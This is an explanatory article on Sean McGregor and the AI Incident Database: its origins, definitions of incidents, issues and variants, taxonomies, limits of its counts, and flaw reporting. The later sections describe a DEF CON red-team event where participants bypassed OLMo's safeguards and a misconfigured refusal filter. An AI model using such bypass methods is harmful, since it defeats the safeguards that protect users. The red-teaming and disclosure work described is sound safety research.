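# Sean McGregor, the AI Incident Database and the reporting of AI failures

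## Why McGregor built a database of AI failures, 2018–2022

Sean McGregor is a machine learning safety researcher who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), an open-source collection of AI incidents, which its editors define as alleged harms or near harms that implicate an AI system. He began the work in 2018, opened the database to the public in November 2020, and now directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that runs it. Early entries describe how a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and how a facial recognition system led police to arrest an innocent person in 2019.

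### McGregor's career

McGregor has a doctorate in computer science from Oregon State University, according to MIT's short biography, *Sean McGregor*. In his earlier research, he used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, to study policies for suppressing wildfires. He also used deep learning in heliophysics, the study of the Sun and its effects on the space around it. He listed two other jobs in the database's launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* (2020). He was a machine learning architect at Syntiant, a startup whose chips run neural networks on small devices, and technical lead of the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a competition for AI projects that address social problems.

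Around 2022 he left Syntiant to work full time on AI assurance, which means finding ways to establish that AI systems are safe enough to use. He then helped start the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of UL Research Institutes, which became a partner of the database in February 2024. In June 2026 he listed his positions as executive director of the Responsible AI Collaborative, fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, member of the OECD's network of AI experts, and founding lead research engineer at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies.

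The AI Incident Database's "About" page lists McGregor as both executive director and an emeritus board member. The executive director runs the organisation from day to day, while the board governs it; emeritus members have no governance position. The board's voting members are now Patrick Hall, Heather Frase and Kristian Hammond. An older version of the page lists McGregor as a voting member, alongside Hall and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Neama Dadkhahnikoo became executive director in July 2022, and Scott Allen Cambo also held the title before McGregor. The current page describes McGregor as a director at DSRI, but this may well be out of date, since Toner's biography there still places her on OpenAI's board, which she left in 2023.

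### The argument for a shared record

The idea for the database arose at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that researchers at Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 to develop good practice in the field. In 2018 its members were discussing a taxonomy of AI failures, a set of labels for sorting and comparing them, and found that nobody had collected any failures to sort. McGregor, who represented the XPRIZE Foundation in the Partnership, knew of the databases that aviation keeps. He promised at one of the meetings to build the equivalent for AI, as he told TechTalks for *The AI Incident Database wants to improve the safety of machine learning* (2021). His slides for a government workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), call the first version "a humble spreadsheet".

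McGregor made the case for the project in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), a paper he posted the day before the launch. He argued that mature industries use records of past failures to make their products safer, while AI developers have no collective memory of the harm their systems already cause, so companies keep making the same mistakes in design, development and deployment. The launch announcement adds that even careful developers make these mistakes because they fail to imagine what can go wrong once a system is in use. McGregor told TechTalks that machine learning makes the problem worse because nobody can completely describe or exhaustively test a system that derives its behaviour from data, and the behaviour can change when the data change.

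A searchable record is the right remedy if a company ships a harmful product because nobody there had heard of an earlier case. It does much less if the company knew of the risk and shipped anyway because delay would have cost it money. McGregor argued in 2021 that once someone has listed and shared the bad outcomes, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms". Removing that excuse is useful, but it does not give a company a reason to avoid harm. McGregor seems to have accepted this. In a profile that the Mozilla Foundation published when it funded the project in 2023, he said that the records were pushing companies to build better systems, but that effective regulation was still necessary.

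### What aviation and computer security contributed

Aviation distinguishes an accident, which involves substantial damage or loss of life, from an incident, which substantially raises the risk of an accident. McGregor's example is a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly but an accident if it burns them in the process. Investigators analyse both, and the industry archives the findings in shared databases. McGregor attributed an eightyfold fall in fatalities since 1970 to decades of improvements prompted by incidents, though the figure cannot separate the effect of shared records from that of better engines, instruments and training.

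His other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which the non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains. In November 2020 the list held more than 141,000 vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in computer security that an attacker could exploit. Each has its own number, so a software maker, a customer and a journalist can all cite it and know that they mean the same weakness. McGregor wanted the same convenience for AI failures. But his numbers identify events rather than weaknesses to repair, so someone who looks one up learns what happened on one occasion and has to work out the cause from the reports.

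That difference also influenced the choice of the word "incident". McGregor reviewed the alternatives in his 2026 slides. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" exclude intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" are too specific. "Incident" covers both a robot's malfunction and a fraudster's fake video. It is also broader here than in aviation, since it includes harm that occurred as well as harm that nearly did.

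The comparison with aviation is limited. Airliners all do roughly the same thing, under rules that specify how to build, fly and maintain them, so a lesson from one aircraft often applies directly to the next. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor acknowledged that AI has no such common setting. His examples were a recognition system that took the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide, and face-swapping software that defeated a bank-style identity check. These have almost nothing in common as engineering problems, so a remedy for one does little for the others.

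The evidence differs as well. After a plane crash, professional investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders and publish a finding on the cause. The AIID's editors have no such access and work mostly from news articles, whose writers may never have seen the system and may have had only the company's statement to go on. An MIT group that rates the harm in each incident warns in its *Harm Taxonomy* that the reports vary in quality and detail, and that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that existing rules still do not reliably ensure that serious AI incidents are reported or independently investigated.

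So the database is good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, but not of how often it does. At the launch, McGregor hoped researchers would use it to follow trends, such as the rate of incidents involving policing. A search for these returned 14 at the time. That number could rise because there were more failures, because more journalists were interested in the subject, or because a volunteer did more work. In aviation, accidents can be divided by the number of flights to give a rate, but the AIID has no comparable count of how often people use the systems it covers.

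### How the database works

A record starts when someone submits an incident report, a single document about an incident, usually a news article. Anyone can submit one, and the site advises people who are unsure whether an event qualifies to send it in. An editor then reviews the submission. If the event is new, it gets the next incident number; otherwise, the editor files the report under the existing number. By 21 September 2026, the incident numbers on the AI Incident Database's home page had reached 1697.

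The database accepts public submissions but depends heavily on staff. On the "About" page leaderboard, Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, has 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from Khoa Lam, a former data editor. Atherton has contributed more than half of the collection, so his reading habits must have some effect on what it contains.

Incident 3 shows why McGregor kept reports and incidents apart. It concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automated flight controls pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The entry held 18 reports at the time of the 2020 paper. Journalists writing in the first days knew little about the flight controls, and later accounts differ over how to divide the blame between the software, the manufacturer and the regulator. A single official summary would have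 obliged an editor to choose among them. With all the reports under one number, a reader can compare them, and a researcher can cite the event without endorsing any one version. (Many engineers would not call the 737 MAX's flight controls AI at all. The first collection was broad on purpose.)

It is easy to confuse incidents with reports. TechTalks wrote in January 2021 that the database had gathered more than 1,000 incidents, but that was the number of reports, and a single well-covered incident may have dozens.

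The site stores the full text of each report and lets visitors search it, so they can find an incident without knowing how it was classified. They can narrow the results by source, author, submitter or incident number. At launch, a search for "facial recognition" returned 89 reports.

Classification comes afterwards, as a separate layer. McGregor let each group that wanted a taxonomy write its own and apply it to the same incidents, so the Partnership's members did not need to agree on which features of a failure mattered most. By early 2021 there were more than 50 member organisations, including technology companies and non-profits. A group that rejects another's labels can ignore them and still use the records. In July 2021, McGregor announced the first complete taxonomy in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has contributed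 a taxonomy that describes harms, and the researcher Nikiforos Pittaras edits another for the technical causes of failure.

Labels make it possible to count incidents by category. Using CSET's labels, the Mozilla Foundation reported in its 2023 profile that racial bias accounted for at least 29% of the classified incidents, more than any other source of harm, and bias by sex for about 18%. These percentages cover only the incidents that editors had collected and labelled by then, and they reflect the unevenness of press coverage. Totals under one taxonomy also cannot be converted into another's, and incidents that nobody has labelled are not counted.

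### The users McGregor had in mind

The launch announcement describes how McGregor expected different people to use the site. In one example, a risk officer at a social network is about to approve an automatic translation feature. She searches for "translate" and gets 40 reports, including incident 72, in which a translation system turned a man's "good morning" into "attack them" and police arrested him. She learns that no available technique can rule out such an error, but that there are ways to reduce the damage, for instance by telling readers clearly that a machine produced the translation. She can then require such a label before she approves the feature.

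The manager of a recommendation service for children could read incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and write content moderation requirements before development began. An engineer building a self-driving car could read incident 36, in which a Chinese system publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her picture on the side of a bus, and add printed faces to the safety tests.

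These cases are imagined, and good evidence of real ones is harder to find. McGregor told TechTalks two months after the launch that people in the field had begun to share incident records to motivate changes to products, but he gave no example. By July 2021, tens of thousands of people from 157 countries had visited the AI Incident Database, and according to its fundraising page it had over 400,000 active users in 2025. These figures show that people read the site, but they don't measure how many risk officers changed anything as a result.

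### From the Partnership on AI to the Responsible AI Collaborative

The Partnership on AI announced the database, which already held more than 1,000 reports, on 18 November 2020. Several people had been keeping informal lists of AI failures and gave them to the project. They included Catherine Olsson (formerly of Google Brain), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Patrick Hall, and a group at CSET. Partnership staff helped in the early stages, and McGregor looked after the project as a volunteer.

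The AI Incident Database became its own organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, in early 2022. On 29 March, *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (Responsible AI Collaborative, 2022) announced that the database's funding had grown fivefold and that the new organisation was hiring. The organisation held its first full staff meeting on 12 July, with people in California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam, as Schwartz (2022) reported in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*. McGregor's title was "Founder, Editor and Product". Dadkhahnikoo, the new executive director, also worked as a product manager at Google for at least part of his time in the post. This was awkward because the database's first entry concerns a Google product, but he had no vote on the board.

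Cause IQ, a directory of American non-profits, gives a later founding date for the Collaborative, 2023. That appears to be the year the tax authority ruled on the organisation. Granted AI, another directory, also dates the ruling to 2023. The Collaborative already had staff by July 2022. It reported its expenses through the Players Philanthropy Fund, a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that handles money for projects without their own arrangements for doing so.

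The March 2022 announcement did not name the donors behind the fivefold increase. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is a likely early source, because its grant investigator Kit Harris was a board observer and the Collaborative's contact at Longview. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $100,000 to maintain the database, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

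The new staff soon added features to the site. In December 2022, McGregor told subscribers in *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments* that people could now submit incidents in 133 languages and read the whole site in English, French or Spanish. Each incident now had tags for the organisations that allegedly built or deployed the system and for the people it allegedly harmed, and an organisation involved in an incident could submit a response.

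## Deciding what counts as an AI incident, since 2022

By late 2022 the database held more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, and a backlog had built up in its review queue. The backlogged submissions described ways AI systems could hurt people, but no event in which one had, so they didn't meet the entry criteria. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second category with looser criteria for these submissions. The three researchers also addressed systems that repeat the same harm too often for anyone to write up every case.

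### Incidents, issues and variants

The paper uses "incident" only for events that are alleged harms or near harms. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to happen or come to light. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Editors do not have to prove the harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that contributors need only a "plausible argument" that the harm occurred.

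The split between incidents and issues comes from computer security, which distinguishes a weakness in web server software from a server's exposure of private data. People should be able to repair the software before any data is exposed. An issue likewise warns that an incident is likely unless the companies using the system act. The split also had a legal motive. American aviation rules always require reports of accidents but leave most reports of lesser incidents voluntary, and McGregor and his co-authors expected AI laws to draw similar lines, in different places in different countries. If a country punished companies for hiding incidents, a company could disclose an event as an issue first and argue later about whether it was an incident.

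Their main example is facial recognition at checkpoints where Israeli security forces screen Palestinians. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but the editors knew of no Palestinian whom the software had misidentified. An editor could argue that the system's existence already violates rights to privacy and non-discrimination, and open an incident. But the criteria also require that the harm would not have occurred without the AI system, and Palestinians might answer that the people running the checkpoint would harm them with or without the cameras. Filing the reports as an issue keeps them in the database without settling that dispute.

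Suppose a newspaper then reports that the software mistook a particular man for a suspect and soldiers detained him. This is an event, so the editors open an incident and attach the nine earlier reports. If the same thing happens to a woman a week later, her case is a variant of his, because the system, its purpose, the technical failing, the harm and the group harmed are the same. An editor can log it under the existing number instead of researching and classifying it from scratch. The same rule would cover text and image generators such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which can repeat one failure thousands of times.

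The rule is hard to apply without detailed evidence, though. Poor lighting might explain one misidentification and an old photograph the next, and an editor could rarely tell which from a news report.

Variants also need a citation format, so the paper extends the incident number to NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. In a made-up example, AIID:5000.3 would be the third variant of incident 5000 in the AI Incident Database, while FR:5000.3 would be an unrelated case in a French national database. A plain 5000 would still refer to the original incident, so old citations would keep working. The namespace is useful only if several organisations number incidents, and in 2022 "AIID" was the only namespace. McGregor and colleagues expected governments to build their own databases and wanted the records to be linkable from the start. In June 2026 McGregor wrote that this federation had not developed in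 the way he had hoped.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Two years later, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, McGregor and four colleagues reviewed the collection for cases that the editing rules handled badly (Paeth et al., 2024). By then the database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. Its working definition now specified harm to "people, property, or the environment", but it still included near misses such as incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. The group planned to bring "issue" into line with "hazard", the term the OECD prefers. For example, the OECD monitor labels an article about possible AI-assisted espionage and cyberattacks a hazard because the article reports no actual harm.

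One difficulty was dating incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because the accusations left families with severe debts and many children went into foster care. The database records the scandal as a single incident, number 101. One could equally argue for a separate incident for each family, which would make the scandal look far larger in statistics. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to date and count, because they run for years and journalists often merge separate episodes into one story.

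Repeated failures cause a similar problem. The database has one entry for a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and another for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes, because the reports gave too little detail for the editors to separate the crashes. Chatbots make this worse because even a rare tendency to invent facts will affect thousands of people if a product has millions of users. Paeth and colleagues recommend variants for such cases, along with specialised collections such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, whose editors know one kind of harm well.

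Some harms affect society without clearly affecting any particular person. In incident 348, YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election result. An injury to any one viewer is hard to identify, but the effect on public life could be serious. The editors include such cases and admit that they are perhaps the hardest to compare with others. The paper has no real remedy for this and leaves open how future reporting schemes should establish harm to a group without identifying a harmed individual.

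The last difficulty is missing evidence. Sometimes the company has facts that the editors lack, and sometimes nobody has them because the system kept no logs or a customer had altered the model. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Compulsory reporting would therefore fill only some of the gaps. Paeth and colleagues suggest that annotators record their doubt by marking each label as "known" or "potential", quoting the passage that supports it and giving a reason, so that a later editor can upgrade or downgrade it. This seems the most useful of their proposals, but only one of the two main taxonomies works this way, and the core database entries do not.

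### Two taxonomies for the same incidents

That taxonomy is Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), by Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor. It classifies the technical causes of an incident. For a false facial match, an annotator might record the goal as identifying a person, the method as a neural network that compares faces, and the failure as unrepresentative training data. The annotator would mark that failure "potential" if the reports contain only hints of it. The site uses these labels for its "Risk Checklists", which retrieve past incidents involving systems like the one a user plans to build.

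The taxonomy from Georgetown's CSET focuses on harm instead. It separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that happened from harm that might happen. Annotators often disagree about intangible harm, which depends on social norms. Better definitions and more specific questions reduced the disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural experiences.

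By the time of the 2024 study, annotators had applied CSET's labels to 214 incidents and the GMF labels to 188, less than a third of the collection in each case. The GMF taxonomy suits accidents better than misuse, and misuse now makes up much of what the editors record. An annotator can label a deepfake scam as a financial harm under CSET's scheme, but has no technical failure to label under GMF, because the software did what the scammer wanted.

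### DSRI and open safety data

Under the database's partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), DSRI took over development of the software, while the Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, remained steward of the data, according to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. DSRI also planned to use the records in its own research on AI assessment and consumer safety. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists four DSRI engineers.

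McGregor argued for this kind of sharing in "Open Digital Safety", an article for the magazine *IEEE Computer*. According to UL Research Institutes' summary, *DSRI Director Sean McGregor Writes on Open Digital Safety*, he calls it a cultural mistake to treat safety as proprietary. He argues that shared safety data lets developers build safer systems "without independently producing repeated harms".

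The database follows this principle as far as it can by letting anyone download the whole collection. But most of what it shares was already public because it came from the press. Testing McGregor's argument would require internal logs, complaints and investigations, which companies mostly keep private for fear of lawsuits.

### Size and automation in 2026

Richards and colleagues at Cambridge downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. By May 2026, McGregor had counted 6,173 reports. The AI Incident Database had reached incident 1697 and report 7977 by September, but these are serial numbers, not totals, and would include any records that editors had since merged or withdrawn.

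The OECD monitor listed about 17,048 entries that month, roughly ten times as many. It collects them automatically from news articles and includes hazards as well as harms. One September entry concerns a study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulation, which the AIID's editors would probably treat as an issue at most.

Human editors cannot easily keep up with that volume, since they have to check each submission against more than a thousand existing incidents. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) built a tool that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report. It converts the report's combined title and description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares this with the vector for each existing incident.

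They trained and tested it on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The tool's first three suggestions included the right incident for 98.2% of the 475 test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard word-matching method. The tool scored 77.2% when it used only titles. In a separate test that added reports in date order, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.3% but dipped to 88.3% in between, so it did not rise steadily with more training data, as the paper concludes it does.

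The tool would spare editors a lot of searching if it worked as well in daily use as in the experiment, but Russo and colleagues did not test this. Every report in the experiment belonged to an incident already in the database, so the results do not show whether the tool can recognise a new one. A person must still make the harder judgement of whether a harm occurred.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents under five taxonomies. The experts worked separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which the researchers used to score the models. Before that discussion, the experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

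On three of the five taxonomies, several models agreed with the final labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. The models did badly on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight scored below chance. The researchers then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, suggest clearer instructions, and with these it reached the experts' level of agreement on all five taxonomies.

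That is encouraging, but agreement between people was itself low. It is probably also easier to agree with a label that two people have discussed than with one person's first impression. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents that they used for the final score, so they plan a larger study with some incidents held back. For now, a chart of severe AI harms by year depends on judgements about which two trained people often disagree.

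### Outside uses

McGregor wrote in *Funding the AIID* (2026) that central banks, intergovernmental organisations, compliance companies and teachers rely on the database. In November 2025 the site transferred enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole database, and he wondered whether some of the visitors were AI agents. The Guardian used the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". McGregor also says the project laid foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which led to work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO.

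In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied how harm happens, using 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a fake video, and malicious use contributed to 198 of them. A company that tests only whether its chatbot gives users accurate answers would miss most of these cases.

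Richards and colleagues asked what companies do after an incident. The database had begun tagging official responses in the hope that companies would explain what went wrong. By March 2025 it had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents, but 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, and none explained what the company had learned or would do differently. The Cambridge group concludes that the collection is a poor source of engineering lessons but a good record of who does and does not answer for failures. That use is valuable, but it differs greatly from the aviation model McGregor began with.

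### Trends the records cannot show

An event enters the database only if somebody notices the harm, a journalist reports it, and a contributor finds the story, which is nearly always in English. Surprising or controversial events are more likely to be included than routine ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the public record contains too many deepfakes and too few failures from inside AI development, which companies have little reason to publicise. Because an incident has to be an event, slow harms such as a loss of creative work hardly appear.

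The final decision about what to include falls mostly to one editor, Atherton. The "About" page names only two incident editors, McGregor and Atherton, and credits Atherton with 3,336 reports and most of the new incidents. Relying so heavily on one person gives the collection some consistency, but also makes the database fragile and its contents lopsided. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and thought the number might reflect the interests of a small group of editors.

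Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026 covers 148 new incident numbers from May to July, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that he had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. This made the record more complete but comparisons between countries more misleading, because Kosovo now appears to have had a sudden wave of AI harm. The same roundup includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. The February 2026 roundup had listed 108 new numbers for the previous November to January, but the higher summer figure does not mean that AI did more damage in the summer.

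So no one can tell from the counts whether AI harm is rising, which kind of harm is most common, or which country or company has the worst record. Better coverage would not entirely solve this, because one entry may cover a single fake photograph or the whole Dutch benefits scandal.

An incident rate is useful only if the incident count is reliable. The OECD reports that AI incidents have recently had more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news, figures that mainly describe journalism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an insurance report with McGregor among its many authors, combined the AIID's generative AI incidents with lawsuits and company disclosures, and compared them with measures of use such as user numbers and business spending. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents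 per unit of use fell by more than 80% over the period.

That could mean that the systems are becoming safer. But according to the report, the AIID may also be missing a growing share of incidents as AI failures become too ordinary to make the news, which would lower the ratio even if the systems were no safer. The report also warns that three annual figures are too few to establish a trend.

In his May 2026 slides, McGregor suggests judging separately whether harm is rising and whether exposure is rising. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which are on the road more, so crashes may increase even as each mile becomes safer. He thinks such estimates of current trends are possible "but also super hard".

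## Reporting flaws before they cause harm, since 2024

The AI Incident Database records a failure only after it has harmed someone or nearly done so. Since 2024 McGregor has also worked on ways to report failures earlier, as flaws. A flaw is behaviour that goes against an AI system's stated or implied purpose or policy, whether or not anyone attacks the system or suffers harm.

Incidents 541 and 623 show why the older terms were not enough. In the first, ChatGPT made up case law that a lawyer then submitted to a court. In the second, Google's Bard allegedly invented legal citations in a case involving Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. Nobody attacked either chatbot, so neither case involved a vulnerability in the computer-security sense, but the false citations still harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts.

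In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) ask whether such harms just reflect a chatbot's known error rate or a deeper problem that its maker should disclose. Two bad court filings aren't enough to tell, because they don't show how often the chatbots invent cases. Someone has to ask the system many legal questions and compare the results with what its maker says it is for.

A flaw also differs from an issue, in the database's terminology, because only a flaw requires such a standard. The facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, for example, can be an issue even if the software works as its makers intended. To call it flawed, a critic would have to show that it departs from a stated or implied purpose.

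### The DEF CON trial

On 9 August 2024, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, the organisers of the Generative Red Team 2 event teasingly told the audience that they would fail to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had deliberately written documentation that the model could not live up to. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Technology companies had no standard way to accept such findings at the time, according to Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024).

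A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, whose Digital Safety Research Institute developed the review process, judged each report on three criteria:

- **Significance:** does the problem matter?
- **Evidence:** do the data support the claim?
- **Consistency:** does the behaviour contradict the model's documentation?

The evidence requirement was unfamiliar to many of the hackers. In ordinary software, one successful break-in is usually enough to prove that a bug exists. A language model's answers vary, and its maker may already admit that some will be bad. In a hypothetical example, a maker might claim in its documentation that a safety filter stops 98% of harmful requests. One request getting through would be consistent with that figure. But if a participant tried 100 requests of one kind and 40 got through, the figure would be badly wrong for that kind. The event's software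 logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide attempts that failed to produce a bad result.

Most submissions tried to bypass the model's safeguards, and many early ones contained just a single successful prompt. On the first day, the panel responded by setting two payment levels, $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. The small bounty gave people a sense of progress but also encouraged them to mass-produce minor bypasses. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying $50 for these and required evidence of a more general failure.

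McGregor and colleagues follow one security engineer through these changes. He was annoyed when the panel rejected his single prompts, earned some $50 bounties, and was annoyed again when the rule changed. After several conversations with the panel, he produced systematic demonstrations that won him two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues conclude that he would not have persisted without both the early payments and the later, stricter rule. That is plausible, but it is based on one person's experience, and he also had a lot of personal help.

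The trial also exposed a mistake by the organisers. OLMo worked with a separate filter, WildGuard, which was supposed to stop harmful exchanges. When WildGuard detected one, the event's software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. The panel discovered this only while processing reports, and the participants had not known about it. Many of their reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two components. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe the performance of the whole system, since that is what people use.

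### From a report on legal advice to a new model card

Another participant, a policy researcher with experience of testing neural networks, focused on the model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The card implied that OLMo supported all common uses of language models, which could be read as including legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or made up. The Allen Institute had disclaimed this use in documentation that the participants had not received. The panel accepted the report and changed the model card to exclude legal advice explicitly.

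According to McGregor and colleagues, this substantially reduces the likelihood that responsible users will repeat incidents 541 and 623. That seems optimistic, because the panel changed the documentation and nothing in the paper suggests that OLMo stopped answering legal questions. A company choosing a model for a legal product might well read the card, but a lawyer with a deadline probably wouldn't.

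The episode also raised the question of how a model card should limit a model's use. Developers usually advertise a model as general-purpose and then forbid particular uses as they prove unsafe, which the paper calls denylisting. The alternative, allowlisting, is to name the permitted uses and treat all others as unsupported. This is closer to how safety engineers work, since they gather evidence that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Under an allowlist, legal advice would have been unsupported until OLMo's developers had evidence that the model was safe for it, without anyone having to find a problem first.

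But a list of permitted uses would also exclude many harmless ones that nobody had thought to assess, and much of a chatbot's appeal is its generality. McGregor and colleagues think the answer is probably a combination. They suggest that an organisation without the expertise to judge flaw reports about a particular use should consider forbidding that use and training the model to refuse requests for it.

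### The 2025 proposal for third-party evaluation

The Allen Institute had invited the hackers to test OLMo, but most people who study commercial chatbots have no such invitation. In March 2025, McGregor and 33 co-authors proposed a system for these uninvited researchers in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that have many uses.

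*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, distinguishes three degrees of independence in evaluation. A company's own staff carry out first-party evaluation, its contractors carry out second-party evaluation, and people who have no contract with it carry out third-party evaluation. Third-party evaluators are more independent and far more numerous, but have less protection. A provider's terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, could cover a script that sends a chatbot hundreds of legal questions.

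Shayne Longpre of MIT, one of the lead authors, described the results in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, an excerpt from a WIRED article. Some people post their methods of breaking safeguards on social media, where anyone can copy them. Others tell only one of the affected companies, and some tell nobody because they fear being banned or prosecuted.

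The first part of the proposal is a standard flaw report. It identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the report should also give how often they appear in response to relevant prompts, so that any researcher could apply the lesson of the DEF CON trial. A report on invented case law, for instance, would state how many legal questions the researcher asked and how many answers cited cases that don't exist.

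Second, each provider would set up a reporting programme with a safe harbor, a commitment not to take legal action against researchers who follow its testing rules, which include protecting privacy and avoiding harm to users. The protection would apply unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken those rules. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the group also wants protection from punitive account bans. A researcher without an account can't do much testing. A company's promises cannot bind prosecutors or other companies.

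The programme would also let researchers submit reports anonymously and stay in touch while the company investigated. Many companies offer only an email address, which is poorly suited to this. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

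The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to the affected developers, companies that build products on their models, data providers, hosting services and government agencies, and eventually to the public. In Incidents 541 and 623, two companies' chatbots produced the same kind of false citation. Under existing practice, a researcher who told OpenAI about the problem would have had to tell Google separately. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper also urges governments to favor systems evaluated by third parties when making purchases.

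### Objections to open reporting

Publishing a flaw can show attackers what to try. The proposal would therefore delay publication, with the center setting the period and considering requests for more time. This is standard practice in computer security, and it works well when the company can fix the flaw before the deadline. For AI, the DEF CON paper leaves open what companies should disclose, when, and which flaws they are responsible for fixing.

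Reviewing reports also takes a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 DEF CON submissions to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. The panel did quick checks first and sent most submissions back at that stage. It still had to answer questions such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and it had legal experts available for other reports. A company with millions of users would face a much wider range of subjects. The paper recommends report templates, public examples of good submissions, and reputation scores that let reviewers filter out people with a poor record. These would save time, but reputation scores could also make it harder for a newcomer with a serious finding to get attention.

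A more basic objection is that computer security practices are poorly suited to other kinds of harm. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the user's intentions, and a picture of a religious figure may be illegal in one country and celebrated in another. McGregor and his co-authors agree that "vulnerability" is often the wrong concept for such harms. They want to keep security's cooperative culture, including its bounties and legal protections, but to judge reports against the maker's own documentation.

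That test is workable, but it gives companies an incentive to promise very little, because it is harder to show that a product violates a vague description. Including implied purposes in the definition helps, but it leads to arguments about what the company implied.

### The gap between AI security and vulnerability disclosure

McGregor is also second author of *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer et al., 2024), which argues that the established methods are inadequate even for deliberate attacks and predicts that attempts to reuse them unchanged are "doomed to fail". Paeth, another co-author, lists the final version under a 2026 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

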